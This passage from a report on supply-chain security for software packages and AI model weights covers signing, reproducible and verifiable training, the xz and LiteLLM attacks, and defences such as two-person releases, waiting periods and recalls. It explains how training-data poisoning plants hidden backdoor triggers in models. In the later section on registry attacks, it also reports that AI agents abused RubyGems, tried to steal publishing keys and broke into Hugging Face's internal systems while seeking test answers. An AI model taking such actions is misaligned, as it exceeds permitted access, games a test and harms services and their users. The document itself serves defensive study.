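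The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It is far easier for a company to sign its own models than for a hub to persuade millions of strangers to sign theirs. A hub can instead sign for its users. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models automatically as people upload them with their usual tools.

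A signature only helps users who know whose signature to expect. The account that published the fake OpenAI model in May 2026 could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid for that account. An honest developer's signature is also valid on a model trained on poisoned data.

### Recording how a file came about

The main standard for such records for software packages is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the contents of a SLSA record, including the source repository, the exact version of the code, the workflow that built the package and the date the record entered a public log. Build level 1 requires a record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 adds protections that stop one build from interfering with another or reaching the signing keys.

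PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024. PyPI (2024) counted more than 20,000 at launch, and Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects were publishing them. Projects get them almost automatically if they use Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved workflow publish releases with a short-lived credential instead of a stored password. PyPI (2025) reports that a growing share of uploads, which totaled 377,000 files in October 2025, came through Trusted Publishing. The registries npm, crates.io and RubyGems have since adopted Trusted Publishing too, according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026).

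Publishing attestations does little if nobody checks them. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the feature, acknowledged in *Attestations* (2024) that installers did not yet verify them. A user who checks them can notice a release that bypassed the project's usual workflow. This is useful when a package contains code that is missing from its public source, as happened with xz and LiteLLM.

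*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes similar records for training. Each would identify the exact version of the dataset and code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and the checksum of the finished weights. The proposal is sensible, but these records would often be easier to falsify than those for packages. When GitHub builds a package, an outside company runs the process and signs the record. Most people train models on machines they control, so someone who slipped extra documents into the data could leave them out of the record. A signed record still gives other people a specific claim to test and somebody to hold responsible if it is false.

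### What reproducible builds have achieved

A compiler turns source code that people can read into a program that a computer can run. Nearly everyone installs the compiled program, so reading the source doesn't protect them if somebody tampered with the compiling. Reproducible builds address this problem. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines a build as reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, environment and instructions can produce an identical copy, bit for bit. If several unrelated people rebuild a package and all get the published file, an attacker would have had to compromise every one of them, or the source itself, to tamper with it.

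Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has been working towards this for more than a decade. The most common obstacles were mundane, such as programs that stored the build time or the name of the build folder. Levsen counts 4,347 bugs that contributors have fixed. By May 2026, independent rebuilds had reproduced 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release, but only 91.1% for one less common type of processor.

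That month Debian's release team began to enforce reproducibility instead of only encouraging it. Debian now holds back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, although maintainers can ask for exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Some developers call Debian's test easy because it repeats the original conditions as closely as possible, while an older test varies them on purpose. Gevers replies that users need to know whether others can reproduce the programs they actually run.

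A computer can also apply the test when it installs software. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, describes a demonstration in which a Debian machine requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders and does not install a package without it.

Rebuilding a program to check it can miss tampering by the compiler, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is itself a program, and people usually compile each new version with an older one. Thompson described a compiler that had been altered to add a backdoor to the login program and to make the same alterations to any new compiler it compiled. The source code of both programs was clean. Everyone who rebuilt them with that compiler would get the same compromised files and wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with them.

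The Debian Wiki points to a method called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect matches its source, unless both compilers contain the same tampering. The comparison works only if compiling is reproducible.

### Why the same training gives different weights

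Training turns a dataset and settings into weights, much as compiling turns source code into a program. But two honest people who run the same training on different machines will usually get different weights, because the machines may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a computer adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. If it adds the first two numbers first, they cancel out and the total is 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't store, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

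Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units working in parallel, and different processor models split them differently. Badash and colleagues had two NVIDIA processors multiply the same two lists of four numbers. One returned 0 and the other 0.0020. Training repeats such sums a huge number of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so tiny differences grow.

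Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that repeated training will produce the same model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), repeated runs with the same software, seed and deterministic settings matched exactly on one type of processor, but runs on three different types produced different models. The number of processors also matters, because it changes how the machines divide up a sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that going from two processors to four changed some of a model's outputs, with 18 times as many changes in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

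A mismatch between two training runs therefore proves nothing by itself. An auditor has to either accept results that are close enough or find a way to remove the differences.

### Checks that accept a near match

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run. A verifier then repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them in small steps, and accepts the run if the results are close to the saved checkpoints.

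Other researchers, including Fang and colleagues in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), soon showed that a dishonest trainer could produce records that passed. The tolerance is a large part of the problem. *ReplayAudit* (2026) points out that an attacker can build up small changes while staying within the range of acceptable answers. The records also take a lot of storage, which Srivastava and colleagues put at 2.78 GB per training step for GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters.

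Models tend to do unusually well for a short time on examples they have just seen. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a verifier use this to test whether a checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the trainer claims to have used just before it. This test withstands several of the attacks on proof-of-learning, but it assumes that models always memorise recent data in this way, which Srivastava and colleagues doubt.

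The test has a more serious gap for poisoning, because the signs of the declared data that it looks for would still appear if a trainer used all of that data and quietly added more. Liu and Sharma (2026) note in *Training Witnesses* that such methods are poor at detecting additions for this reason. A few hundred extra documents can be enough for a backdoor, so the method is weakest where an open project most needs it. It is better at catching a trainer who skipped part of the promised work.

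### Making two runs match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between processors instead. Their trainer calculates in a more precise number format than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which erases most of the tiny discrepancies. A few remain because the processors' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one processor gets 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

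With the rounding log, training matched exactly across all three types of processor for both GPT-2 and an image classifier. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log was about 18 to 20 MB per step, less than a hundredth of what proof-of-learning would store. A dishonest trainer could tamper with the log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer choose among nearly identical models, not plant a particular backdoor. They leave a full analysis of that risk to future work.

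If the final weights differ, the two sides can find the step where the runs diverged by comparing checksums of the weights, which each side saves at regular points during training. They compare the checksums from the middle of the run, then those from the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons.

Gensyn's dispute system, Verde, narrows the search further to one operation within the step. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) report in *Verde* that recomputing this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Verde needs no rounding log because its software library, RepOps, makes every processor add numbers in the same order.

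Training a language model with a billion parameters this way took 67% longer on a data-centre processor and 374% longer on an older, smaller one. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter took 126% longer. Someone also has to repeat the whole job. The original Verde worked only when each party used a single processor, which rules out most pretraining.

Cryptography offers a way to check training without repeating it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer creates a mathematical proof that the stated procedure produced the weights, and a verifier can check it quickly without seeing the data. But Arun and colleagues estimate that creating such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the task itself. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, compared with six seconds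 for their own method.

### From small tests to a complete model

In September 2026 Gensyn released a language model whose entire pretraining anyone can check. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 processors over about 28 days. An auditor can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on a single NVIDIA processor, an ordinary PC processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the published result.

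RepOps makes all these machines add numbers in the same order and handle combined operations, extremely small numbers and random draws in the same way. Where machines differ, all of them have to behave like the least capable. The training data stay in one fixed order regardless of the number of processors, so an auditor's single machine processes the same text in the same order as the original 48.

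Many auditors check different steps, so no volunteer has to repeat the whole run. Each step has to start from the weights the previous step ended with. If auditors check only some of the steps, they can miss false ones. Checking a random 10% of the run would give them about a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, but only a 10% chance of catching a single false step.

Rhyner and colleagues report that exactly repeatable training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. OPEN-1B scored 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text.

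Other recent methods suggest that making training exactly repeatable will take less extra computation. CertiSum relies on 4-bit numbers being so coarse that a processor can usually add them without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. It identifies most of the sums that need no rounding and recalculates all the others exactly. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA processors and got identical results.

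Liu and Sharma's system stores a short fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeats a random sample of training steps. They prove that a change to the weights must either appear in the fingerprint or affect so many weights that the sampling is likely to catch it. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, though an attacker who controls the machine would have a strong reason to try.

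The table summarises the overheads. They are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured them against different kinds of ordinary training.

| Method | Main test | Added time for the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 20–40% |
| Verde's RepOps | Training a 1-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor | 67% |
| OPEN-1B | Complete pretraining, 1.6 billion parameters | 420–580% |
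| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% |
| CertiSum | 8 to 14 billion parameters, larger inputs | 12–61% |

Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, places no burden on the trainer. It recreates on an ordinary processor exactly what an NVIDIA graphics processor would have calculated. Its results matched for every large matrix multiplication they tested, on three generations of hardware. The auditor needs to know which processor the trainer used, and the software still has to perform its operations in a known order.

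Many companies already train deterministically, chiefly to find bugs. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. DeepSeek could presumably repeat its own run, but outsiders can't without the data.

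### Which models other people can repeat

Few popular models come with enough information for anyone to try to repeat their training. Donaghy and colleagues sort public models by what their developers release. The table lists these categories and adds what an outsider can check in each.

| What the developer releases | Examples | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with incomplete information about the data | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM | Whether the files are unchanged and, if signed, who issued them |
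| Weights, data and training recipe | OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia | What is in the data, and whether the recipe gives a similar model |
| All of these, with exactly repeatable steps | OPEN-1B | Whether each step produced the published weights |

Repeating a model's training is useful even if the result isn't identical. If someone follows OLMo's recipe and gets a model that behaves differently on some topic, that is a reason to investigate. The new model could also serve as the clean reference that several backdoor detectors need. But it can't rule out a small undeclared addition to the original data, because the two sets of weights would differ anyway and ordinary comparisons would not reveal a hidden trigger.

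The cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, that gives

6 × 13 billion parameters × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

A modern data-centre processor might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so repeating the training once would take about 14,000 processor-hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $42,000. A company or a well-funded institute could pay that to check an important base model, but few volunteer projects could.

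The estimate is also too low for exact replay. The same formula gives about 2,700 processor-hours for OPEN-1B, but the real run used about 32,000. Exact arithmetic accounts for much of the gap, though the formula also assumes very efficient use of the hardware.

Fine-tuning is short enough to repeat as a check. One pass over 5 million tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly nine minutes on one processor. Even if exact replay took 6.8 times as long, it would finish in about an hour. Most contributions to a hub are derivatives of existing models, so for many of them the serious obstacle to repeating the training is missing data rather than computing time.

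A project can therefore ask contributors for the dataset and settings instead of the weights, and do the training itself. Debian does much the same when it compiles packages on its own machines. The project then doesn't need to match anyone else's weights bit for bit, because it publishes the weights from its own run. If the volunteer with the tax model submitted her work this way, the maintainers could train the adapter in minutes, and nobody could poison it with data that the project had never seen. This wouldn't work for contributors whose data is private, or for models that took months to train.

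### What an exact repetition cannot show

Repeating a training run on poisoned data produces the same poisoned model. If 250 of the documents contain a trigger, every honest auditor will get the same backdoored weights and correctly confirm that the stated inputs give the stated output. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

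OPEN-1B's training collection contains about 332 million documents from four public sources, most of them web pages. Auditors can establish that the model was trained on this collection and nothing else, but not that the collection is clean. Donaghy and colleagues relied largely on the filtering that the sources' creators had already done. But because the collection is fixed, if someone later finds poison in one of those sources, anyone can look up whether the model was trained on it and at which step.

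Thompson's argument also applies to the tools. Two of OPEN-1B's sources were filtered with trained classifiers that selected web pages by quality, so a tampered classifier could have favoured bad pages long before the auditable part began. Many fine-tuning datasets contain answers written by another model, which can pass on a bias that nobody notices in the text. A fine-tuned model also inherits whatever is in its base model, however carefully people repeat the fine-tuning.

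OPEN-1B's auditors all repeat the training with the same library as the original run, RepOps, so a fault or backdoor in it could affect the run and every audit in the same way. The remedy would be a second implementation, written by other people, that gives the same bits, an approach that worked for compilers. Hawkeye is a partial example, since it reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplication with separate software that anyone can read. Nobody has yet repeated a complete language-model training run with two independent sets of tools.

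## Protecting releases from hijacked accounts and malicious maintainers

Even if a project can prove how it made a model, whoever controls its releases can publish something else under the same name. An attacker can get that control by becoming a maintainer or by stealing a maintainer's login. No one is publicly known to have poisoned a popular model's weights in either way, but attackers have used both methods against ordinary software packages, including some that AI developers rely on.

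### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

The compression tool xz comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin helped design its file format in the 2000s and maintained the tool as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of xz's releases.

Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch in October 2021 and followed it with more useful work. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in and, after Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses involved have never turned up anywhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to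 pressure Collin.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. On 24 February 2024 they published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. A month later, several new accounts urged Debian to adopt the next version, 5.6.1, which also had the backdoor. When one Debian contributor objected to an outsider making such a large update, one of the new accounts replied that fixing a bug mattered more than a policy debate.

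Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software and had no role in xz, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slow. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public a day later, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then, the backdoor had reached Debian's testing version and Fedora's test releases, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

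### What the xz release got past

Stronger account security would not have stopped this attack, because Jia Tan was using their own account. Their record would also have reassured anyone who checked it. According to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, Jia Tan had written more than 500 patches for several projects since early 2022.

Code review missed the backdoor partly because the attacker had put most of it in compressed test files that people can't read. The project's notes had long explained that many of these files had no source code. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository, which did not look suspicious because release archives often contain a few extra files. Model weights pose the same problem as the test files on a far larger scale, since reviewers expect them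 to be unreadable.

Automated tests did not catch the backdoor either. Google runs a free service that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to find bugs. In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings to receive its reports about xz. In July, for those tests only, they turned off a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Cox notes that this second change could have been innocent by itself.

Users of Gentoo, another version of Linux, reported crashes on the day of the release, although an ordinary bug probably caused them. On 4 March, developers of Red Hat's versions of Linux began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults. The backdoor caused these errors. Jia Tan, who was responsible for the backdoor, published a misleading fix, quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors, and released 5.6.1. People accepted Jia Tan's explanation. A project can reduce the risk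 of being misled in this way by having someone other than the release's author investigate unexplained faults.

Securelist also reports that Jia Tan made the malicious changes at hours when they had rarely worked before. It suggests that Jia Tan may have been in a hurry, or that another person or a team may have been using the account. It does not rule out that Jia Tan earned the position honestly and that somebody manipulated them in early 2024. In that case, judging their character correctly in 2022 would not have prevented the attack.

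### Stolen publishing rights

Attackers who steal a publishing token don't need to spend years becoming trusted maintainers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two PyPI packages: LiteLLM, which lets programs use language models from many companies, and Telnyx, which connects programs to a communications service. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the attackers used a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner they had already compromised. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

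PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad LiteLLM versions. The first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package 3 hours 42 minutes after its upload.

LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. The bad versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned. Daniel Hnyk separately counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, as Willison (2026) summarises on his blog. The two counts differ on how long the bad versions were available, but both show that a thief can reach many users before anyone responds. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed a bad version.

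The xz backdoor lasted more than 300 times as long as the LiteLLM malware, partly because someone who hijacks an account has to act before the real owner notices, while a trusted maintainer can wait. The LiteLLM malware also tried to steal from everyone who installed it, so thousands of machines showed evidence of the attack. The xz backdoor did nothing obvious until the attacker contacted a particular server.

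In December 2024, attackers took over the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular package for image-recognition models. According to Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, they first compromised the project's GitHub workflows and then its PyPI token. PyPI removed four bad versions: 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The attackers published the last two after the project had already responded to the first two, which shows that removing a bad release does not end an attack if the attackers still have a working token.

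Stolen tokens can also spread an attack from one project to the next. In September 2025, a worm (a program that copies itself) known as Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintained.

A related campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, affected hundreds of npm and PyPI packages in May 2026 and reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. It exposed the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but it still had to replace the certificates because a signature made with a stolen one would have looked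 genuine.

### Old names with new owners

An attacker can sometimes take over a trusted name without breaking into anything. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that another person could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish models at its old addresses. Programs that identified a model only by its name would then download the new owner's files. The researchers showed that this could affect Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, which still listed some models whose original accounts no longer existed.

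Pinning an exact revision protects users when someone else registers a deleted account's name, because the new owner's files have different identifiers and the download fails instead of fetching a replacement. Strong passwords don't help, since the original owner has left. A hub could solve the problem for everyone by permanently retiring the name of any deleted account that had published a model.

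Email addresses have the same weakness. If a maintainer lets a web domain expire, whoever buys it can receive the maintainer's password-reset messages. An attacker took over the PyPI package ctx this way in 2022. PyPI now stops trusting an address when its domain enters the expiry process, and Willison reports that it did so for more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025. The check takes few resources and needs no help from maintainers.

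### Attacks on the registry or hub

Attackers can also target the service all these projects share. On 11 and 12 May 2026, AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main package registry for the programming language Ruby. They got around the site's email confirmation to create many accounts. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the activity from the packages the agents left behind. RubyGems closed registration for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages.

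Most of the packages seem to have been a roundabout way of reading the web. They made a separate documentation site run code that fetched public information from British local councils. But the agents also tried to steal other users' publishing keys through a flaw the registry did not yet know about.

Kitts and colleagues attributed the attack to OpenAI partly because hundreds of package names contained "oai". Muncaster's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, but called their tasks benign. Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that the registry could not confirm from its own evidence who was responsible, and found no sign that the agents had succeeded in stealing a key.

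The flaw was serious even if the attackers failed. According to RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), the site could give one person's key to someone else for up to an hour. RubyGems found no misuse in its access logs, but the logs covered only a recent part of the years the flaw had existed. It fixed the flaw in July and cancelled the old keys. Adlam notes that the leak never exposed RubyGems' short-lived publishing credentials.

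Closing registration stopped the flood and let existing users keep publishing, but it also kept out every honest newcomer. It was only a temporary solution, and Kitts and colleagues found that the agents published five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

The break-in at Hugging Face that July went deeper. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models carried it out between 9 and 13 July while looking for answers to a test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents took control of company machines, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal systems. They reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used.

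Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or apps, and verified that its own published software was clean. That is reassuring, but less so than checking every model against a trusted copy would be. The incident also shows that an intruder may be able to threaten millions of repositories without stealing any maintainer's password.

A project can protect itself by keeping the checksums of its releases somewhere other than the hub. If someone breaks into the hub again, the maintainers can download their own files and check them against those checksums in a few minutes. Checksums displayed beside the files are much less useful, because an intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the checksums too.

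### Protecting the right to publish

Filippo Valsorda, a developer of security software, sorted 18 attacks on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025 by cause. The table gives his counts, as Willison reports them, and the most direct defence against each cause.

| How the attacker gained control | Cases | Most direct defence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, or tricking someone into giving up a login | 5 | Passkeys or hardware security keys |
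| Stolen long-lived credentials | About 5 | Short-lived credentials |
| GitHub workflows that could leak credentials | 4 | Workflows that outsiders cannot influence |
| A handover to someone who proved untrustworthy | 3 | A second person to approve releases |
| An expired domain | 1 | No longer trusting the email address |

Fifteen of the 18 attacks began with a weakness in logins, credentials or automation. Projects can fix most of these weaknesses without judging whether anyone is trustworthy. The sample is small, and it probably undercounts patient, malicious maintainers like Jia Tan because it includes only discovered attacks.

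Strong login is the simplest defense. PyPI has required two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, so a stolen password alone is no longer enough to publish a release. A thief can still trick someone into typing a temporary code into a fake page. Passkeys and hardware keys prevent this by checking the site's address before they respond.

These measures can't protect a maintainer whose computer the attacker already controls. In March 2026 attackers personally targeted a maintainer of Axios, an npm package with 101 million weekly downloads, and published two malicious versions. In September the developers of the Rust programming language warned of fake video calls about jobs or projects, in which the caller persuades a maintainer to install malware. Anyone who publishes a popular model should expect similar attacks.

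The next defence is to make credentials expire quickly. A traditional token works until somebody cancels it, so a thief can use it months after stealing it. Trusted Publishing uses short-lived credentials instead, and LiteLLM and Telnyx switched to it after the attacks. A project that switches also has to delete its old tokens, or a thief can keep using them.

Short-lived credentials move much of the risk to the workflow that receives them, since an attacker who controls the workflow can publish through it. PyPI therefore advises projects not to let outsiders trigger the workflow or insert text that it will run as a command. PyPI also recommends fixing the exact version of every tool the workflow uses. Otherwise, an update can bring a compromised tool, such as Trivy, into the workflow.

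On a model hub, a training script that only downloads a dataset should have a read-only token, and an upload script should have a token that can change only the repository it uploads to. Few people need permission to replace a project's main release, and a maintainer who leaves should lose that permission promptly.

Registries can also limit the changes a stolen credential allows. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused to add new files to a release more than 14 days old. Larson explains that this stops attackers from adding a bad file to an old, stable version that people already trust, though nobody is known to have tried it. An attacker can still publish a new version, but that is easier to notice.

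### Requiring a second person

Two-person release requires someone other than the author to approve each release before it is published. PyPI supports part of this through GitHub, where a project can make its publishing workflow wait for a review. However, if the same maintainer can start and approve a release, the review adds a step for someone who hijacks that maintainer's account, but it doesn't require a second person.

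The approval must also be impossible to bypass. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials to publish directly to PyPI, with no matching release on GitHub. A required review on GitHub would not have stopped them while PyPI still accepted the old token. The token would have been useless if the reviewed workflow had been the only way to publish.

It is less certain that a second person would have stopped the xz attack. Collin trusted Jia Tan and had little time, so he might well have approved version 5.6.0. To find the activating script, he would have had to build the release archive himself and examine every difference from Jia Tan's copy, including the legitimate ones. After the attack, Arch Linux and the Haiku operating system switched to building xz from its public repository. They no longer have to trust an archive that one maintainer prepared, but the unreadable test files were in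 the repository too.

Looking at a model's files is a weak review. If the model is cheap enough to train, the second reviewer should screen the data, repeat the training and publish the model from their own run.

Many projects have only one active maintainer, and pressing that person to add another can increase the risk. Collin was under that kind of pressure when he gave Jia Tan more control. The second approver also has to be a different person, not a second account run by the same attacker. A small project might ask a maintainer from an established project to approve its few important releases, without giving that person the power to publish alone.

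Registries need the same protection for their own systems. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ruby ecosystem's central package repository* (2024) found that RubyGems did not require several people to approve changes to its live service. One compromised employee there could have affected far more users than a compromised package maintainer.

### Testing a three-day wait

Users can protect themselves from many bad releases by not installing new versions immediately. With a waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, the installer ignores any version less than a set number of days old. Willison lists seven package tools, including pip and npm, that added or improved this option between September 2025 and February 2026.

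The table compares a three-day wait with the time each attack lasted before a quarantine or public warning.

| Release | Time until quarantine or warning | Result of a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | No exposure |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | No exposure |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days | Wait ends 31 days too early |
| xz 5.6.1 | 20 days | Wait ends 17 days too early |

The three-day wait is about 28 times as long as LiteLLM's bad versions were available, so it would have worked even if PyPI had responded far more slowly. It would not have protected users from the xz backdoor, but a five-week wait would have. Users of stable Linux versions effectively had that longer wait, because those versions adopt new software slowly.

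Waiting that long for every update would be dangerous, since some fix flaws that attackers are already using. According to PyPI, two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. This exception is sensible if the tool relies on an independent security advisory rather than the uploader's description of the release.

Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem. If every user waited three days and nobody examined new releases in the meantime, they would all install the malware on the fourth day. In practice, security researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages, and some users will always install updates at once. Automated checks help too, but RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) reports that its own systems detect 70% to 80% of the packages it removes, so people have to find the rest.

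### Why poisoned weights may give no warning

The xz backdoor was discovered because it caused side effects such as Valgrind errors and slow logins. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen passwords to a server, and anyone who opened the package could find the program that did it. A backdoor in a model's weights may leave none of these clues.

A typical language model performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for each token, whatever its weights are. Poisoning changes the weights but adds no steps, so the model takes the same time and memory as before. It also doesn't start another program or contact a server. The tax model could respond to a trigger with a false deadline that the user might have no reason to doubt, and no crash report or network monitor would record anything unusual.

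Agents are a partial exception, because a poisoned agent may send data to an attacker. A network monitor could catch this if the agent is allowed to contact only a short list of addresses. If the agent's job is to browse the web and send email, the malicious message may look like normal work.

A waiting period is therefore much weaker for weights than for software. A three-day wait was enough for LiteLLM because the malware's behavior exposed it within hours. Nobody has comparable figures for poisoned weights, and a model that behaves normally for every user who doesn't know the trigger may look as safe after a year as it did on release.

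A project can test the model during the wait. Three days is enough to run a backdoor scanner, compare the new version's answers with the previous version's, and repeat a short fine-tune. Meanwhile, the project could publish the weights as a test release and keep the old version as the default. Users could try the new version, but software that automatically fetches the model would not receive it until the tests were complete.

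### Quarantine and recall

When someone finds a problem with a release, the registry's first job is to stop more people from downloading it. PyPI's quarantine blocks installation while administrators investigate. Because they can lift it if the alarm was false, they can act on reasonable suspicion instead of waiting for proof.

PyPI can also quarantine a package automatically if enough trusted reporters flag it, as happened with Telnyx. That quarantine took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than the 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM, which PyPI's staff handled themselves. Automation should still help on nights and weekends, when no administrator may be available. Giving trusted reporters more weight also makes it harder for someone with many accounts to take down a legitimate project.

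A report of poisoned weights is harder to confirm than a report of a malicious script. An investigator can read the script, but a strange answer from a model could be an ordinary mistake, and the model may not repeat it. Users should therefore report the exact revision, the full prompt and the settings they used. A hub that receives several similar reports about one version has a good reason to pause downloads, even if nobody has identified what input triggers the behavior.

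The project then has to remove the attacker's access, restore the last good version and tell users what to do. Removing access should come first, as the Ultralytics attack showed. The notice to users should list the checksums of the bad files, so that people can check whether they have them, and explain what harm the files could have done.

Deleting the files is rarely enough. Someone who installed the bad LiteLLM versions also had to replace the passwords and keys on that computer. Someone who used a poisoned coding model would have to review the code it had written, which might already be running in other products. They would also have to check any model they had trained on its answers.

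Recall also takes time even when a company has a direct connection to its users. After Mini Shai-Hulud, OpenAI gave users of its Mac apps about a month to update before the old certificates became invalid. Hubs usually have no such deadline, since downloaded weights keep working as long as someone keeps the file.

Mirrors, which are copies of a registry or hub on other servers, can keep distributing a bad release after the original is removed. One of the malicious GGUF models from November 2026 was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Adlam advises Ruby developers to check private mirrors, stored builds and caches for suspicious packages.

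Checksums can find exact copies of a backdoored model, but not modified versions. A quantized copy or a merge has a different checksum but may still contain the backdoor. For some models, these modified copies reach far more people than the original. If DeepSeek had withdrawn only its own copy of V4.1 Flash in autumn 2026, it would have stopped less than a tenth of the combined downloads of that copy and an outside group's quantized version.

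A hub could improve on this by using the links it already creates between models and their derivatives. When it quarantines a base model, it could automatically put a warning on every declared descendant and notify the owners. It should not delete the descendants without checking them, because some may have been made from an earlier, clean version. If the volunteer had to recall her tax model, the warning would reach the person who made the laptop copy and named her model as its source, but not someone who had merged her weights into another model without saying so.
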